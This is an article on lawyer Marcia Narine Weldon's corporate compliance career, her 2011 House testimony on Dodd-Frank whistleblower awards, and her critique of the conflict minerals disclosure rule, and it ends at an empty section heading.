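# Marcia Narine Weldon: From Corporate Compliance Officer to Law Lecturer

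## Legal training and compliance work at Ryder System

Marcia Narine Weldon is an American lawyer who directs the Transactional Skills Program at the University of Miami School of Law, a set of courses on drafting and negotiating contracts. She held that post in September 2025, according to the University of Miami's *Transactional Skills Program bridges classroom and boardroom, preparing graduates for real-world practice* (2025), and the law school's *Transactional Skills Program Faculty & Leadership* lists her as a lecturer. Before she taught, she spent about twelve years at Ryder System, a transportation and supply-chain company, where by her own account she established the global compliance program. A compliance program is the set of policies, training, audits, reporting channels and discipline that a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking by its own people.

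### From Columbia to Ryder

Most of the dates in Weldon's early career come from a statement she made to a U.S. House subcommittee under the name Marcia Narine. In *Legislative Proposals to Address the Negative Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provisions*, Narine (2011) said she earned a bachelor's degree in political science and psychology from Columbia University in 1988 and a law degree from Harvard in 1992. *Professor Marcia Narine Weldon*, a profile by her present employer, the University of Miami, adds that Jack Greenberg, a civil rights lawyer who taught at Columbia, suggested a legal career after reading her undergraduate paper on civil rights law and social change. Business did not much interest her then. She told the university that she took the law school admission test because it was the only graduate entrance exam without math questions.

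After Harvard she clerked for Justice Marie Garibaldi of the New Jersey Supreme Court, then became a commercial litigator in the New York office of Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen and Hamilton, a large law firm. Her cases included securities fraud. In 1996 she moved to Miami to practice labor and employment law at another large firm, Morgan, Lewis and Bockius. Securities and employment law overlap in whistleblower disputes, where an employee may accuse a company of deceiving its investors and then of punishing the person who reported it.

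Ryder, which moves and stores other firms' goods, hired her in 1999 as senior counsel for labor and employment. The company reported 2007 revenue of $2.8 billion for its supply-chain segment, which includes a service that supplies customers with vehicles, drivers, routing and scheduling. By 2011 Ryder had over 28,000 employees worldwide.

She moved from the legal department to the supply-chain division, where she was group director of human resources for almost eighteen months. In her last job at Ryder, which she held until May 1, 2011, she was vice president of global compliance and business standards, deputy general counsel (the rank below a company's top lawyer) and chief privacy officer. Her statement to Congress doesn't give a starting date for either job. The University of Miami's *When human decision-making meets a perfect storm* (2025) also calls her a former chief ethics and compliance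 officer, which looks like another name for the same work.

It is harder to establish how much of the company she oversaw. The university's profile lists her responsibilities as compliance, business ethics, privacy, government relations, environmental compliance, enterprise risk management, corporate responsibility and the labor and employment legal programs. A biography on a lawyers' well-being site, *Prof. Marcia Narine Weldon*, has the same list in the same order, as does the contributor page at Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade news site, except that it omits environmental compliance. The similar wording suggests that all three come from one text that she or an employer supplied, so they count as a single source. The university's profile is also the only source for her 1996 move to Miami, and she is the source for the claim that she established Ryder's global program, under two general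 counsels, the chief executive and the board. All of this is plausible, but it is self-reported, as most career histories are.

### How a compliance program works

American criminal law gives companies a strong reason to watch their staff. In *Whistleblowers and Rogues*, a law review article that drew on her compliance work, Narine (2012) explained that a company is liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, even when they disobey its rules. An effective compliance program can lower the penalty but does not remove the liability.

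The Federal Sentencing Guidelines, the US guidance for judges on punishment, link an organization's fine to its compliance program. The chapter on organizations took effect on November 1, 1991, according to Jackson and Grilli in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. The judge first derives a base fine from the seriousness of the offense, then calculates a culpability score, which measures how far the organization itself was to blame. The score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. An effective compliance program lowers the score and therefore the multipliers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) still follows this order.

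A company may benefit long before any sentencing. Narine Weldon told Congress that the Department of Justice also consults the Guidelines when it decides whether to charge a company, postpone prosecution on conditions or drop the matter. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and directed the Sentencing Commission to review the rules for organizations. The revised version took effect in November 2004, and she credited it with much of the growth in compliance programs that followed. She gave no figures for that growth, but the incentive she described is real.

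Her written statement lists the steps that the 2004 Guidelines ask of a company. With some detail from the text of the rule, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2010), they are:

1. The company writes standards and procedures that make a violation less likely. If its sales staff can set prices, for example, it needs rules against price-fixing.
2. It makes a senior person, such as a compliance and ethics officer, responsible for the program. Whoever runs the program from day to day must have adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.
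3. It gives substantial authority only to reputable people. The company has to consider what it knew about a manager's past misconduct and also what a careful check would have turned up.
4. It trains people for the positions they hold. That means directors and executives as well as ordinary employees and, where appropriate, outside agents.
5. It audits and monitors its operations, and it publicizes a channel through which people can report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation.
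6. It disciplines people consistently, including those who should have caught a violation and did not.
7. After a violation it takes steps to prevent another like it, and changes the program if necessary.

She wrote these seven steps as eight clauses because she separated auditing from the reporting channel, which the Commission puts in one item. *Reflections on the Impact of the "Seven Elements"*, in the ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, also separates them but still lists seven, because it has no heading for vetting managers. Her summary is stricter than the rule in two places, which matter more than the count. She wrote of an anonymous reporting system, whereas the Commission says only that the system may allow for anonymity or confidentiality. She also wrote of discipline for people who failed to detect a violation, but the rule refers to people who failed to take reasonable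 steps to detect it, which is fairer to a manager deceived by a clever fraud.

A transport company might hire a customs agent abroad who bribes officials to release trucks at the border. If the company follows the Guidelines, it will already have identified border clearance as one of the parts of its business where crime is most likely. It bans such payments in writing, checks the agent's history and trains both the agent and the local managers. An auditor looks for unexplained fees in the agent's invoices. If the auditor misses one, a clerk who notices it can call the hotline. The company then investigates, ends the contract, disciplines the manager who approved the invoices and tightens its checks on other agents. If prosecutors still take up the case, the company can show them a record of these steps.

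Describing her job at the same hearing, she said that a compliance officer assesses risks, develops policies, travels to train staff, and interviews employees and agents (House Committee on Financial Services, 2011). At a company of Ryder's size, this work had to be formal because the Commission expects large organizations to commit more resources than small ones, which may rely on staff meetings and a manager who walks around the workplace. The Commission also says that large companies should, as appropriate, encourage smaller business partners to set up compliance programs.

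Under the Guidelines, failing to detect one offense does not by itself make a compliance program ineffective, but repeated similar misconduct raises doubt about whether the company took reasonable steps.

In *Whistleblowers and Rogues*, Narine argued that companies gain most from compliance programs that appear to satisfy the Guidelines but do not detect or deter much. A company wants to know about an embezzler because the embezzler is stealing from it. It may prefer not to know about a bribe, which may bring it business and which managers have to act on once they learn of it. This is a serious concession from someone who had run a program built on the seven steps, because it means a company can complete every step and still prefer not to look very hard.

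### Why boards rely on the seven steps

A company's directors have a legal duty to oversee the people who run it from day to day. Narine Weldon told Congress that boards use the Guidelines to make sure that an effective compliance program exists. Under the Guidelines, directors must understand the program's content and operation and exercise reasonable oversight of it. If the senior executive responsible for the program delegates its daily operation, the person who runs it should typically report to the board or one of its committees at least once a year.

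This turns a director's vague duty into questions that a compliance officer can answer. Who is in charge, and can that person reach the board without going through the chief executive? Have managers in high-risk jobs had training that fits those jobs? What did the auditors find, and what did the company change afterwards? A board that regularly asks such questions has some evidence of diligence, and the company has a better claim to a lower fine if something goes wrong. Directors see little of this first-hand, so they depend heavily on what employees are willing to report and what the compliance officer passes on to them.

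That is why the officer's independence matters. At the hearing, Narine Weldon pointed to the 2010 revision of the Guidelines, which by her account favors a compliance officer who reports to the board. In her written statement, she added that an officer who reports to the general counsel must still have unfettered access to the directors. Her own situation was similar, since she ran compliance while she was deputy general counsel. This arrangement creates tension because the general counsel's job is to defend the company, and a compliance officer may have to tell the board things that make the company harder to defend.

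### The hotline calls from Brazil and China

The reporting channel depends on employees more than any other part of a compliance program does. A company can write a policy or order an audit on its own, but a hotline works only if people trust it enough to call. Ryder's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2024) directs suppliers who suspect a violation to a 24-hour telephone and online helpline, the compliance and ethics department, or human resources staff. The code dates from long after Weldon left, so it is weak evidence of what she set up.

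The best evidence she gave the subcommittee that the Ryder program worked was that its hotline eventually received calls from Brazil, China and elsewhere in Asia. When she began to travel for the company years earlier, she said, people in many countries had warned that no employee would ever call a hotline and that workers there preferred to go to regulators.

Welch (2021) supports this inference in *Value of Compliance Data Slides*, arguing that firms with more hotline reports are not worse firms and that the number of reports, adjusted for company size, is a reasonable first measure of a program's health. Welch also notes that geographic spread tends to reduce reporting, so calls from distant offices are more informative than calls from headquarters. NAVEX, which hosts the slides, sells hotline services and has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds up. Misconduct happens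 in every large company, and a quiet hotline more often means that employees are afraid to use it or have never heard of it.

She acknowledged to the subcommittee that employees have a rational, normal fear of reporting anything, from an unpleasant manager to a chief executive who is stealing from the pension fund. Given that fear, a first call from an office where everyone had predicted no calls is evidence that somebody there knew the number and thought calling was worth the risk.

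Her story suggests that people in places where the company had expected silence had started to use the channel. That is a narrower claim than the one she drew from it, and it is not evidence that misconduct fell. She doesn't say how many calls there were, when they came, what the callers reported or what Ryder did about it. Calls can rise because trust has grown, but also because the local workforce has grown or because there is more to report. The number of reports per employee would be more informative. In an example from Welch's slides, one business unit produced 0.5 reports per 100 employees, the corporate center 6.1, and the company as a whole 2.5. At that overall rate, a company with 28,000 employees would receive about 700 reports. A few calls from Brazil would be a high rate if Ryder had fifty people there, but a low one if it had five thousand. Testing her conclusion would also require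 knowing how many reports proved true, how the callers fared afterwards, and how often auditors or regulators found serious violations that nobody had reported.

That narrower claim gave her reason to defend the hotline when Congress changed the incentives for using it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that President Barack Obama signed on July 21, 2010, offered payments to people whose tips led to large penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of publicly traded companies. They could qualify without first telling their employer. Narine Weldon left Ryder the following spring for an academic career. Ten days after her last day, she told the House subcommittee, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the new payments would teach employees to bypass the hotlines that companies had spent years persuading them to use.

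## The 2011 testimony on whistleblower awards

The House subcommittee met on May 11, 2011 to discuss a bill that Representative Michael Grimm of New York had drafted to change the new payments before the SEC finished its rules for them. The draft would have made most employees report internally before they went to the SEC. It would also have let the SEC choose to pay nothing, and barred whistleblowers from hiring lawyers on a contingency fee, which is a share of the award. Three of the four witnesses spoke for business: Narine for the Chamber of Commerce, Robert Kueppers for the accounting firm Deloitte, and Ken Daly for the National Association of Corporate Directors. The fourth, Geoffrey Rapp, taught law at the University of Toledo and defended the Dodd-Frank Act as Congress had passed it.

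Narine, a former compliance officer, told the subcommittee that her views were her own and not those of her former employers, but her written statement carried the Chamber's name on its cover. She was also an advocate on the issue. She disclosed in a note to her 2012 article, *Whistleblowers and Rogues*, that she had worked with advocacy groups and legislators on draft whistleblower legislation.

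### What an award pays

A person qualifies for an award by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects. If the SEC collects only $2 million of a $5 million sanction, for example, the whistleblower receives between $200,000 and $600,000. The money comes from a separate fund, which Congress created so that awards would not reduce what victims recover, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021). Rapp's written statement pointed out that the SEC could avoid paying an award by settling for $999,999, just under the threshold.

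Congress set the 10 percent minimum after an earlier program had made few awards. From 1988 the SEC could pay for tips about insider trading but did not have to, and by 2010 it had reportedly paid a total of $160,000 to five people. Rapp and Maxine Waters, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, both cited this record in opposing the part of Grimm's draft that would have made awards optional again.

Narine did not object to paying whistleblowers in itself. When Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked whether she saw anything wrong with paying a whistleblower who takes risks and helps society, she answered "No." Her five objections were about whom an employee should tell first, what the SEC should pass on to the company, who should be able to collect an award, and how far a company could still discipline a whistleblower.

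### Why she wanted employees to tell the company first

Narine objected mainly that an employee could go straight to the SEC without alleging that the company's own reporting channel was broken. She thought this treated every company as if it behaved at the lowest possible level. She said responsible firms had spent years and millions of dollars on compliance and were now suffering because the SEC had failed to heed a man who repeatedly warned it about Bernard Madoff, whose fraud she put at $65 billion.

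She based the legal side of this argument on the 2010 revision of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. By her account, the revision set three conditions for credit besides the compliance officer's access to the board. The company must discover the wrongdoing before outsiders do, and it must promptly tell the government after investigating. The compliance officer must not have taken part in the violation or deliberately ignored it. A company cannot discover much wrongdoing unless its employees report it internally. If the SEC pays them to go to the SEC instead, the government finds out first and the company loses the credit.

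That summary made the revision sound broader than it was. Under the Sentencing Commission's manual, a company normally gets no credit for its compliance program if senior executives took part in the crime. Since 2010, an exception has let the company keep the credit if it meets all four conditions. Another provision lowers the score of a company that reports its own offense before the government is close to discovering it, so the incentive she described did exist. But the direct conflict she saw with Dodd-Frank is sharpest when senior people are guilty, and she thought an employee might need to report outside the company in those cases.

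She also predicted that irresponsible companies would abandon compliance programs, assuming that employees would report externally anyway. Grimm said much the same about his own hypothetical corporation. The incentive could just as well have the opposite effect. A company that fears a report to the SEC has more reason to run a hotline that employees trust, because a complaint it handles well may never reach the SEC.

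She proposed that whistleblowers be required to report internally first to qualify for an award, unless they alleged that no viable, independent channel existed or that the entire executive team was involved. Her examples of a viable channel were a credible anonymous hotline or email system, an independent auditor, a board member or the general counsel. When Robert Hurt, a Republican from Virginia, asked about the difference between one rogue employee and a corrupt leadership, she said nobody could expect an employee to report to a company that was "dirty at the top." She said an employee who merely thought that retaliation would follow should still report internally, but one with a legitimate reason to think the channel useless could go to the SEC and collect an award.

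Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, had already replied that anyone about to turn on the mob "shouldn't first tell the mob." He later conceded that not everyone in the corporate world belongs to the mob, and said he would expect many employees to report internally without seeking a reward.

Rapp's objection was more practical. Before contacting anyone, an employee would have to judge whether the fraud reached high enough for an exception to apply, and a wrong guess would forfeit the award. Most people would report internally to be safe, which in a serious fraud might give the culprits time to cover it up. The rule would also be hard to apply to someone who reported a client, a subsidiary or a competitor. Narine herself varied in what she would require of a whistleblower. In her written statement she asked only for an allegation that the internal channel was no good, but in her answer to Hurt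 she asked for a legitimate reason to believe it.

How much that difference matters depends on how often companies punish people who speak up. Rapp cited studies in which 82 to 90 percent of whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under duress or were demoted, and one in which more than 60 percent reported that other firms in their industry had blacklisted them. Waters said that people do not run eagerly to the SEC when they may lose their jobs, retirement savings and friends. The percentages probably overstate the danger for an ordinary hotline caller, because studies of whistleblowers are unlikely to include employees who complained quietly and whose companies quietly fixed the problem. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, cites later work by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), who found retaliation in the vast majority of the suits they studied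 under the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the government. Lawsuits are also a selected group, but these figures still make it difficult to dismiss fear of retaliation as speculation, and Narine had told the same hearing that such fear was rational.

Rapp also doubted that employees would race to the SEC for money, because so few cases would pay. He cited a study of 1978 to 2002 in which the SEC imposed monetary penalties in only 8 percent of its enforcement actions, with a median sanction in those below $1 million. That would leave fewer than 4 percent of actions above the $1 million threshold for an award. This figure is probably too low, because the threshold counts all monetary sanctions, including profits that wrongdoers have to give back. By September 2021, returned profits and interest made up more than $3.1 billion of the nearly $5 billion in sanctions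 from cases with successful whistleblowers. Rapp was right about the odds for any single tipster, which have stayed poor. The SEC received over 12,200 tips in fiscal 2021, its busiest year until then, and made awards to 108 people, many of whom had sent their tips years earlier.

He also had evidence that financial awards encourage employees to report fraud. In industries where the False Claims Act applies, employee tips accounted for 41 percent of fraud detection, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. This evidence supports offering awards, which Narine accepted, but it has little bearing on whether an employee should have to tell the company first.

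### What the SEC passes on to the company

The SEC did not plan to inform companies automatically when it received tips about them. Narine thought this would let misconduct continue, since the company has the best access to documents and witnesses and could act at once. She wanted the SEC to tell the company immediately unless it had a legitimate reason not to. Kueppers gave the subcommittee the example of an employee who notices an accounting problem late in the fourth quarter and tells only the SEC, whose staff do not get to it in time. The company publishes its annual results, investors rely on them, and the company later has to restate them.

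Rapp replied that the SEC usually contacted the company anyway, though it might hold back at the start of an insider trading case or where it feared that somebody would destroy documents. Grimm, who supported the change, said that the SEC and the FBI always went to the company very soon because the company had the information. This undercut the case for a new duty. His better argument for notification was that an overloaded SEC might not look at a tip for eight months, while a company could stop a dishonest trader the same day. That argument applied to honest companies, and Narine's exception for a legitimate reason would have covered many of the dishonest ones, so she and Rapp were closer to agreement on this than on anything else.

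### Lawyers, compliance staff and guilty informants

She next objected to awards for lawyers, compliance officers, auditors and others whose jobs already oblige them to deal with wrongdoing. They should have to go "up before out," she wrote, reporting to the general counsel, the compliance officer or the board before anyone external. Daly wanted similar exclusions. Nobody at the hearing answered her directly, but Rapp's statement offers grounds for a reply. It describes whistleblowers as often highly trained professionals who can understand a complicated fraud, and the people she wanted to exclude are the most likely to recognize it. But a company also has to trust these people with its problems, and a compliance officer who could earn a million dollars from a violation has little reason to fix it quietly.

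She was also uneasy about whistleblowers' lawyers. At a recent panel, she had asked one whether he would tell a client to use the company's reporting channel. By her account, he said that he might or might not, and that his role was to maximize the award. He also said he could imagine asking a company for a settlement before going to the SEC. She told the subcommittee that lawyers on contingency fees might, even subconsciously, let a fraud grow until the award was larger. Rapp answered that waiting is risky because somebody else may report first, and the information is then no longer original. Her account of one lawyer's remarks is also weak evidence against the record Rapp cited from False Claims Act practice, which has the same kind of fee. He said it showed no evidence of clients delaying reports to let fraud grow.

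One of her examples concerned informants who were themselves guilty. She told the subcommittee that while at Ryder she had learned of an agent in Bangladesh whose conduct exposed the company to liability, and had dismissed him. The transcript is garbled here, but the context makes clear that she meant bribery. She said such a person could call the Justice Department and the SEC, confess to ten years of bribes, and collect a share of the company's fine. Rapp thought this very unlikely, because the proposed rules dealt with people convicted in connection with a fraud and the employer could sue for its losses. Scott Garrett, the Republican chairman, noticed that an informant who had not been convicted might still be paid.

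Garrett was right. The SEC now treats guilt mainly as a reason to pay less. It reduced three awards in fiscal 2024 and four in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Narine wanted culpable whistleblowers to get nothing. That rule would be cleaner, but it would silence some of the few people who know how a bribe was paid.

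### What a company may still do to a whistleblower

She worried that the retaliation rules left unclear whether a company could still dismiss a whistleblower who stole from it, harassed a colleague or stopped coming to work. She asked Congress to confirm that it could, provided the reason was legitimate and unrelated to the report. No witness opposed this modest request. Daly went much further, asking that employers be able to discipline people who circumvented the company's compliance system, which might have included anyone who went straight to the SEC.

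The SEC has since ruled out that idea by forbidding anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible violation. In 2021 the agency charged a broker-dealer whose compliance policies and training materials told employees not to speak to any regulator without prior approval. It brought eleven such actions in fiscal 2024, including one in which J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlement agreements with its clients. Some of the obstruction came through the compliance function, which her argument had mostly presented as helpful to employees.

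### Did employees bypass their companies?

The SEC published its final rules in June 2011, a month after the hearing. It rejected compulsory internal reporting and tried to encourage it with incentives instead. Whistleblowers may receive a higher percentage for using the company's reporting channel, or a lower one for interfering with it. An employee who reports internally can also receive an award if the company passes the information on to the SEC. In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal reports had led the employer to investigate and report itself. That is close to the sequence Narine wanted, though it happened without the internal reporting requirement she had asked for.

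Her prediction that employees would bypass their companies is hard to test. The latest available figure on internal reporting covers fiscal 2021, when about 60 percent of the 108 award recipients were current or former insiders. More than 75 percent of those insiders had raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew, before they went to the SEC. That is about 49 of roughly 65 insiders, leaving about 16 who had done neither.

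This figure appears to support Rapp, who had said that most whistleblowers see themselves as loyal employees and would report internally without a rule, but it overstates internal reporting because it counts people who said nothing and merely believed that their boss knew. It also covers only award winners, so it doesn't show how many employees reported internally and stopped there, or how many would have called a hotline if the SEC had offered no money. A proper test would compare hotline use before and after 2011 at similar companies, including some that the program didn't cover.

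Some evidence supports her. Cleary Gottlieb, where she had once been a litigator, noted in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) that the share of insiders who won awards without first reporting internally was higher in fiscal 2021 than before. With about 65 people in the group, a one-year change could easily be chance. The next year's figure would have helped, but Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023) found that the SEC dropped it from the fiscal 2022 report without explanation, after including it in every report since fiscal 2014. The fiscal 2025 report omits it too.

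The Supreme Court gave employees a separate reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), it held that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Those who tell only the company must rely on other laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose protections Rapp had called complex and limited. The SEC changed its rules to match in 2020, and Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) warned that the change could lead whistleblowers to report to the SEC first. A cautious employee may now do so for protection, even with no interest in an award. If internal reporting has fallen since 2018, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the ruling from that of the awards Narine criticized.

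The SEC's award totals cannot settle this. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025, but two people shared about $98 million of the 2024 total. The totals also depend on how large the sanctions were, how much the SEC collected and when it finished with old claims. Gordon Schnell, a partner at Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says the SEC has become more rigid about what qualifies for an award and how much it pays. The firm has a stake in the matter, but such a change would lower the totals even if employees behaved exactly as before. Tip counts cannot settle it either, because two people sent some 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025.

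In *Whistleblowers and Rogues*, Narine made the larger claim that the award law would not deter companies from securities fraud or bribery. The evidence contradicts this, at least in part. Platt, a critic of the program's secrecy, cites empirical studies suggesting that the program has deterred certain types of securities fraud.

### A defense for companies that can prove their programs work

In 2012 Narine was appointed to the Labor Department's new Whistleblower Protection Advisory Committee. The committee advised the department on the fairness, efficiency and transparency of the whistleblower protections that its Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces. In December 2012 LexBlog listed twelve voting members, with four representing management, four labor, three the public and one the state safety agencies. These protections concern retaliation rather than awards, so the committee's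 work was closer to the fear of retaliation she had acknowledged before Congress than to the payments she had opposed.

In an article the same year, Narine turned from employees' incentives to companies'. Even a good compliance program could not remove a company's liability, so she proposed an affirmative defense. A company could escape conviction for an employee's crime by proving that its compliance program was effective and that an independent third party had audited it or a government agency had certified it in advance. She suggested starting with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials.

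The proposal fits her diagnosis better than the 2011 remedy did. She had conceded that existing law rewards programs that look right but detect little, and an outside audit is at least an attempt to expose them. It could also have eased Rapp's difficulty about the frightened employee, who would no longer have to guess alone whether the company's hotline was credible. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the audit itself may look right and detect little. A certificate issued in January is also weak evidence that no one paid a bribe in October. Narine cites Philip Wellner, a legal writer who opposes such defenses and would remove the credit for compliance programs from the Guidelines, arguing that it encourages spending on programs that do not deter crime.

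She also wrote in the article that some firms use agents and suppliers who skirt local law to meet their obligations, and that managers know or should know that the targets are impossible to meet legally. Her example was Apple and its manufacturers in China, where the people harmed were factory workers who had no share in the company and, in most cases, no hotline to call.

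## Human rights in supply chains and the limits of disclosure

Narine was interested in people at the far end of supply chains before she wrote about Apple's factories. In her May 2011 statement to Congress, she said she was a founding member of a foundation for education and for reducing maternal and infant mortality in Congo, and that she was researching international human rights. That September she went on a research trip to Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), a region at war since the 1990s. There she saw United Nations personnel trade donated clothes, which were meant to be free, to miners for bags of minerals.

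She mentions the trade in a footnote to *From Kansas to the Congo*, a 2013 law review article about the conflict minerals rule. Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas added the provision behind that rule to the Dodd-Frank Act days before the act passed, after an earlier bill of his failed.

### What the rule requires

Conflict minerals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold whose trade may finance armed groups in or near the DRC. Manufacturers use the four metals in phones, food cans, machine tools and jewelry, among many other things. The Dodd-Frank Act does not forbid anyone to buy them. Section 1502 of the Act instead directed the SEC to make companies investigate and publish where their minerals came from. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and the first reports were due by the end of May 2014. As Narine describes the original version, a company went through these steps:

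1. It checked whether the rule covered it. The rule applied to any company that files reports with the SEC, whatever its size, if one of the four minerals was necessary to a product that it made or hired others to make. Tiny quantities counted too.
2. It made a "reasonable country of origin inquiry." In practice, it asked its suppliers, who had to ask their own suppliers, and so on back toward the smelter.
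3. If the minerals came from somewhere else, or from scrap, the company explained on a special SEC form how it knew this, and put the explanation on its website.
4. If it had reason to believe that the minerals might have come from the DRC or one of nine neighboring countries, it investigated further. It then published a report on the products, the facilities that processed the minerals, the country of origin and its efforts to find the mine.
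5. It stated whether the products were "DRC conflict free" and had an independent auditor examine the report. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, it could answer "undeterminable" and skip the audit.

Consumers and investors were then supposed to avoid companies with bad reports. Those companies would press their suppliers to stop buying from mines that armed groups controlled or taxed, leaving the groups with less money for fighting. For this to work, a shopper in Ohio has to care enough about a report to buy a different phone, and the lost sale has to affect what a trader in Bukavu buys.

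The SEC expected the rule to cover about 6,000 companies, some of which had tens of thousands of suppliers. It put the cost at $71.2 million, while the National Association of Manufacturers, a business group, estimated $9 billion to $16 billion. Chris Bayer and Elke de Buhr, whose study Narine cites, estimated $7.93 billion. With estimates this far apart, critics had reason to complain that nobody had properly weighed the costs against the benefits.

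### Why she expected the rule to hurt miners

Narine shared the law's aim but thought its supporters had misunderstood the war. The Enough Project, the most effective group campaigning for the law, had linked rape in Congo to Western demand for electronics. She called this a simpler and more media-savvy way to draw attention to a complicated crisis. Armed groups also fought over land, identity and citizenship. Soldiers and police, who sometimes went months without pay, preyed on civilians too. One study found that civilians had committed about 70 percent of the reported sexual violence in two areas. Other researchers noted that the M23 rebels had not tried to take important mining sites within their reach. Cutting off mineral money might weaken some attackers but would do little to stop the others.

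She also disputed how much the world depended on Congolese minerals. Supporters of the law often said the country held 70 to 80 percent of the world's coltan, the ore that yields tantalum. She cited a figure of about 10 percent. If that was right, buyers could avoid Congo fairly easily, and she predicted that many would.

Her years in compliance show most in this part of the argument. Someone has to trace a bag of ore from a riverbed through middlemen, roadblocks and border posts to a smelter in Asia. Along the way, a company's agent will meet officials who expect bribes in Congo, which the anti-corruption group Transparency International then ranked 160th of 176 countries. One bribe could expose the company to prosecution under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act even if it had told the agent not to pay, and whoever reported the bribe might collect a whistleblower award. A careful board would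 conclude that the safest supply chain was one that avoided Congo. That would create a boycott no law had ordered and put miners who had never paid a militia out of work.

She had some early evidence for this. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011, and many miners blamed what they called "Obama's law" for their lost income. Participants in a trial of due diligence guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported that many suppliers wanted to boycott Congo because of the American law. In *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, a working paper that Narine used, Seay wrote that the law had created a de facto export ban and put between tens of thousands and 2 million miners out of work.

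That range is too wide to show much except that the harm was serious. Kabila's ban also makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from the American law, since closing the mines would have ruined miners even without it. Still, buyers were pulling back before any company had to file a report, as she would have expected.

She doubted that shoppers would act on the disclosures anyway. People say they want to buy from responsible companies, she wrote, but they usually choose based on price and convenience. Her examples of public shaming had mixed results. Hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles County had cut food-borne illness by 13 percent, whereas a California law on forced labor in supply chains had produced mostly vague statements from clothing companies. The restaurant result is a poor guide to conflict minerals, because diners protect their own health when they avoid a restaurant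 with a bad grade. Phone buyers get no such benefit and may have no clearly better phone to choose.

### What she proposed instead

In 2013 Narine wanted the government to delay the rule so that it could do a proper cost-benefit analysis, the European Union and Canada could prepare parallel laws, and a new review could include the Congolese people affected. During the delay, she wanted the government to carry out a 2006 law on aid to Congo. That law's fifteen objectives included a professional army and police force, humanitarian relief and better management of natural resources.

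The 2006 law addressed more of the causes she had identified, but her own article gives reasons to doubt it would have worked. She reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that corruption, failed governance and poor infrastructure hampered efforts under that law. She expected disclosure to fail for the same reasons. Waiting for Europe would also have taken a long time, because the EU's rules for mineral importers did not apply until 2021.

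In January 2013, she joined former ambassador Jendayi Frazer and Peter Pham in a brief that made this argument in support of a lawsuit against the rule. The plaintiffs were the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, for which she had testified in 2011. She wrote that she had signed the brief because of the harm to the Congolese, not to defend business's commercial interests. Her article supports that explanation, though the brief also served those interests.

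Two years later she extended her criticism from one rule to human rights disclosure in general. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council had endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and both should provide remedies when someone is harmed. The principles do not bind companies, and many governments and stock exchanges had turned to disclosure requirements. In the abstract of *Disclosing Disclosure's Defects*, Narine (2015) wrote that "these efforts do not work." She argued that readers were overloaded by too many disclosures, and that too few consumers or investors punished bad companies by boycotting their products or selling their shares.

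Her remedy was an eight-factor ethical test that people could apply to a company using its existing disclosures or their own questions. The test requires more work from the public than the disclosure laws do. If too few people act on a report a company hands them, working through eight factors probably would not lead many more to act. A pension fund with a research staff might use the test, but a shopper probably would not. The test also created no new legal duty for companies to prevent harm, which limits how far it could go beyond the disclosure she criticized.

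### The case for making companies report

Supporters of disclosure can reasonably argue that a company may change its behavior merely because it fears that a journalist, an activist or a large investor will read its report, even if critics are right that nobody reads the reports. The Enough Project published rankings of 24 leading electronics companies by their progress on conflict minerals, so shoppers could compare them without reading any filings. By 2012, before the first SEC reports were due, Apple had identified 175 smelters and 218 suppliers that used the minerals. Its work showed that a company could trace a good part of its supply chain, though few companies have Apple's power over suppliers.

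There is also statistical evidence against the broadest form of Narine's claim, that disclosure generally fails to change behavior. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) found that public attention to conflict minerals disclosures had effects consistent with a "reputational cost hypothesis," the idea that companies respond because bad publicity is expensive.

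Disclosure can also support stronger laws. France, Germany and Norway require some companies to look for human rights harms in their operations and supply chains and to act on what they find. *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*, a study of reports by thirty leading companies under those laws, argues that disclosure is critical to making them work. That seems right, since outsiders can hardly judge an investigation that a company keeps to itself. But a reporting requirement does little if companies can meet it with generalities, and the study concludes that only the German law's requirements are detailed enough to have a chance of making companies more accountable.

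### What happened after companies began to report

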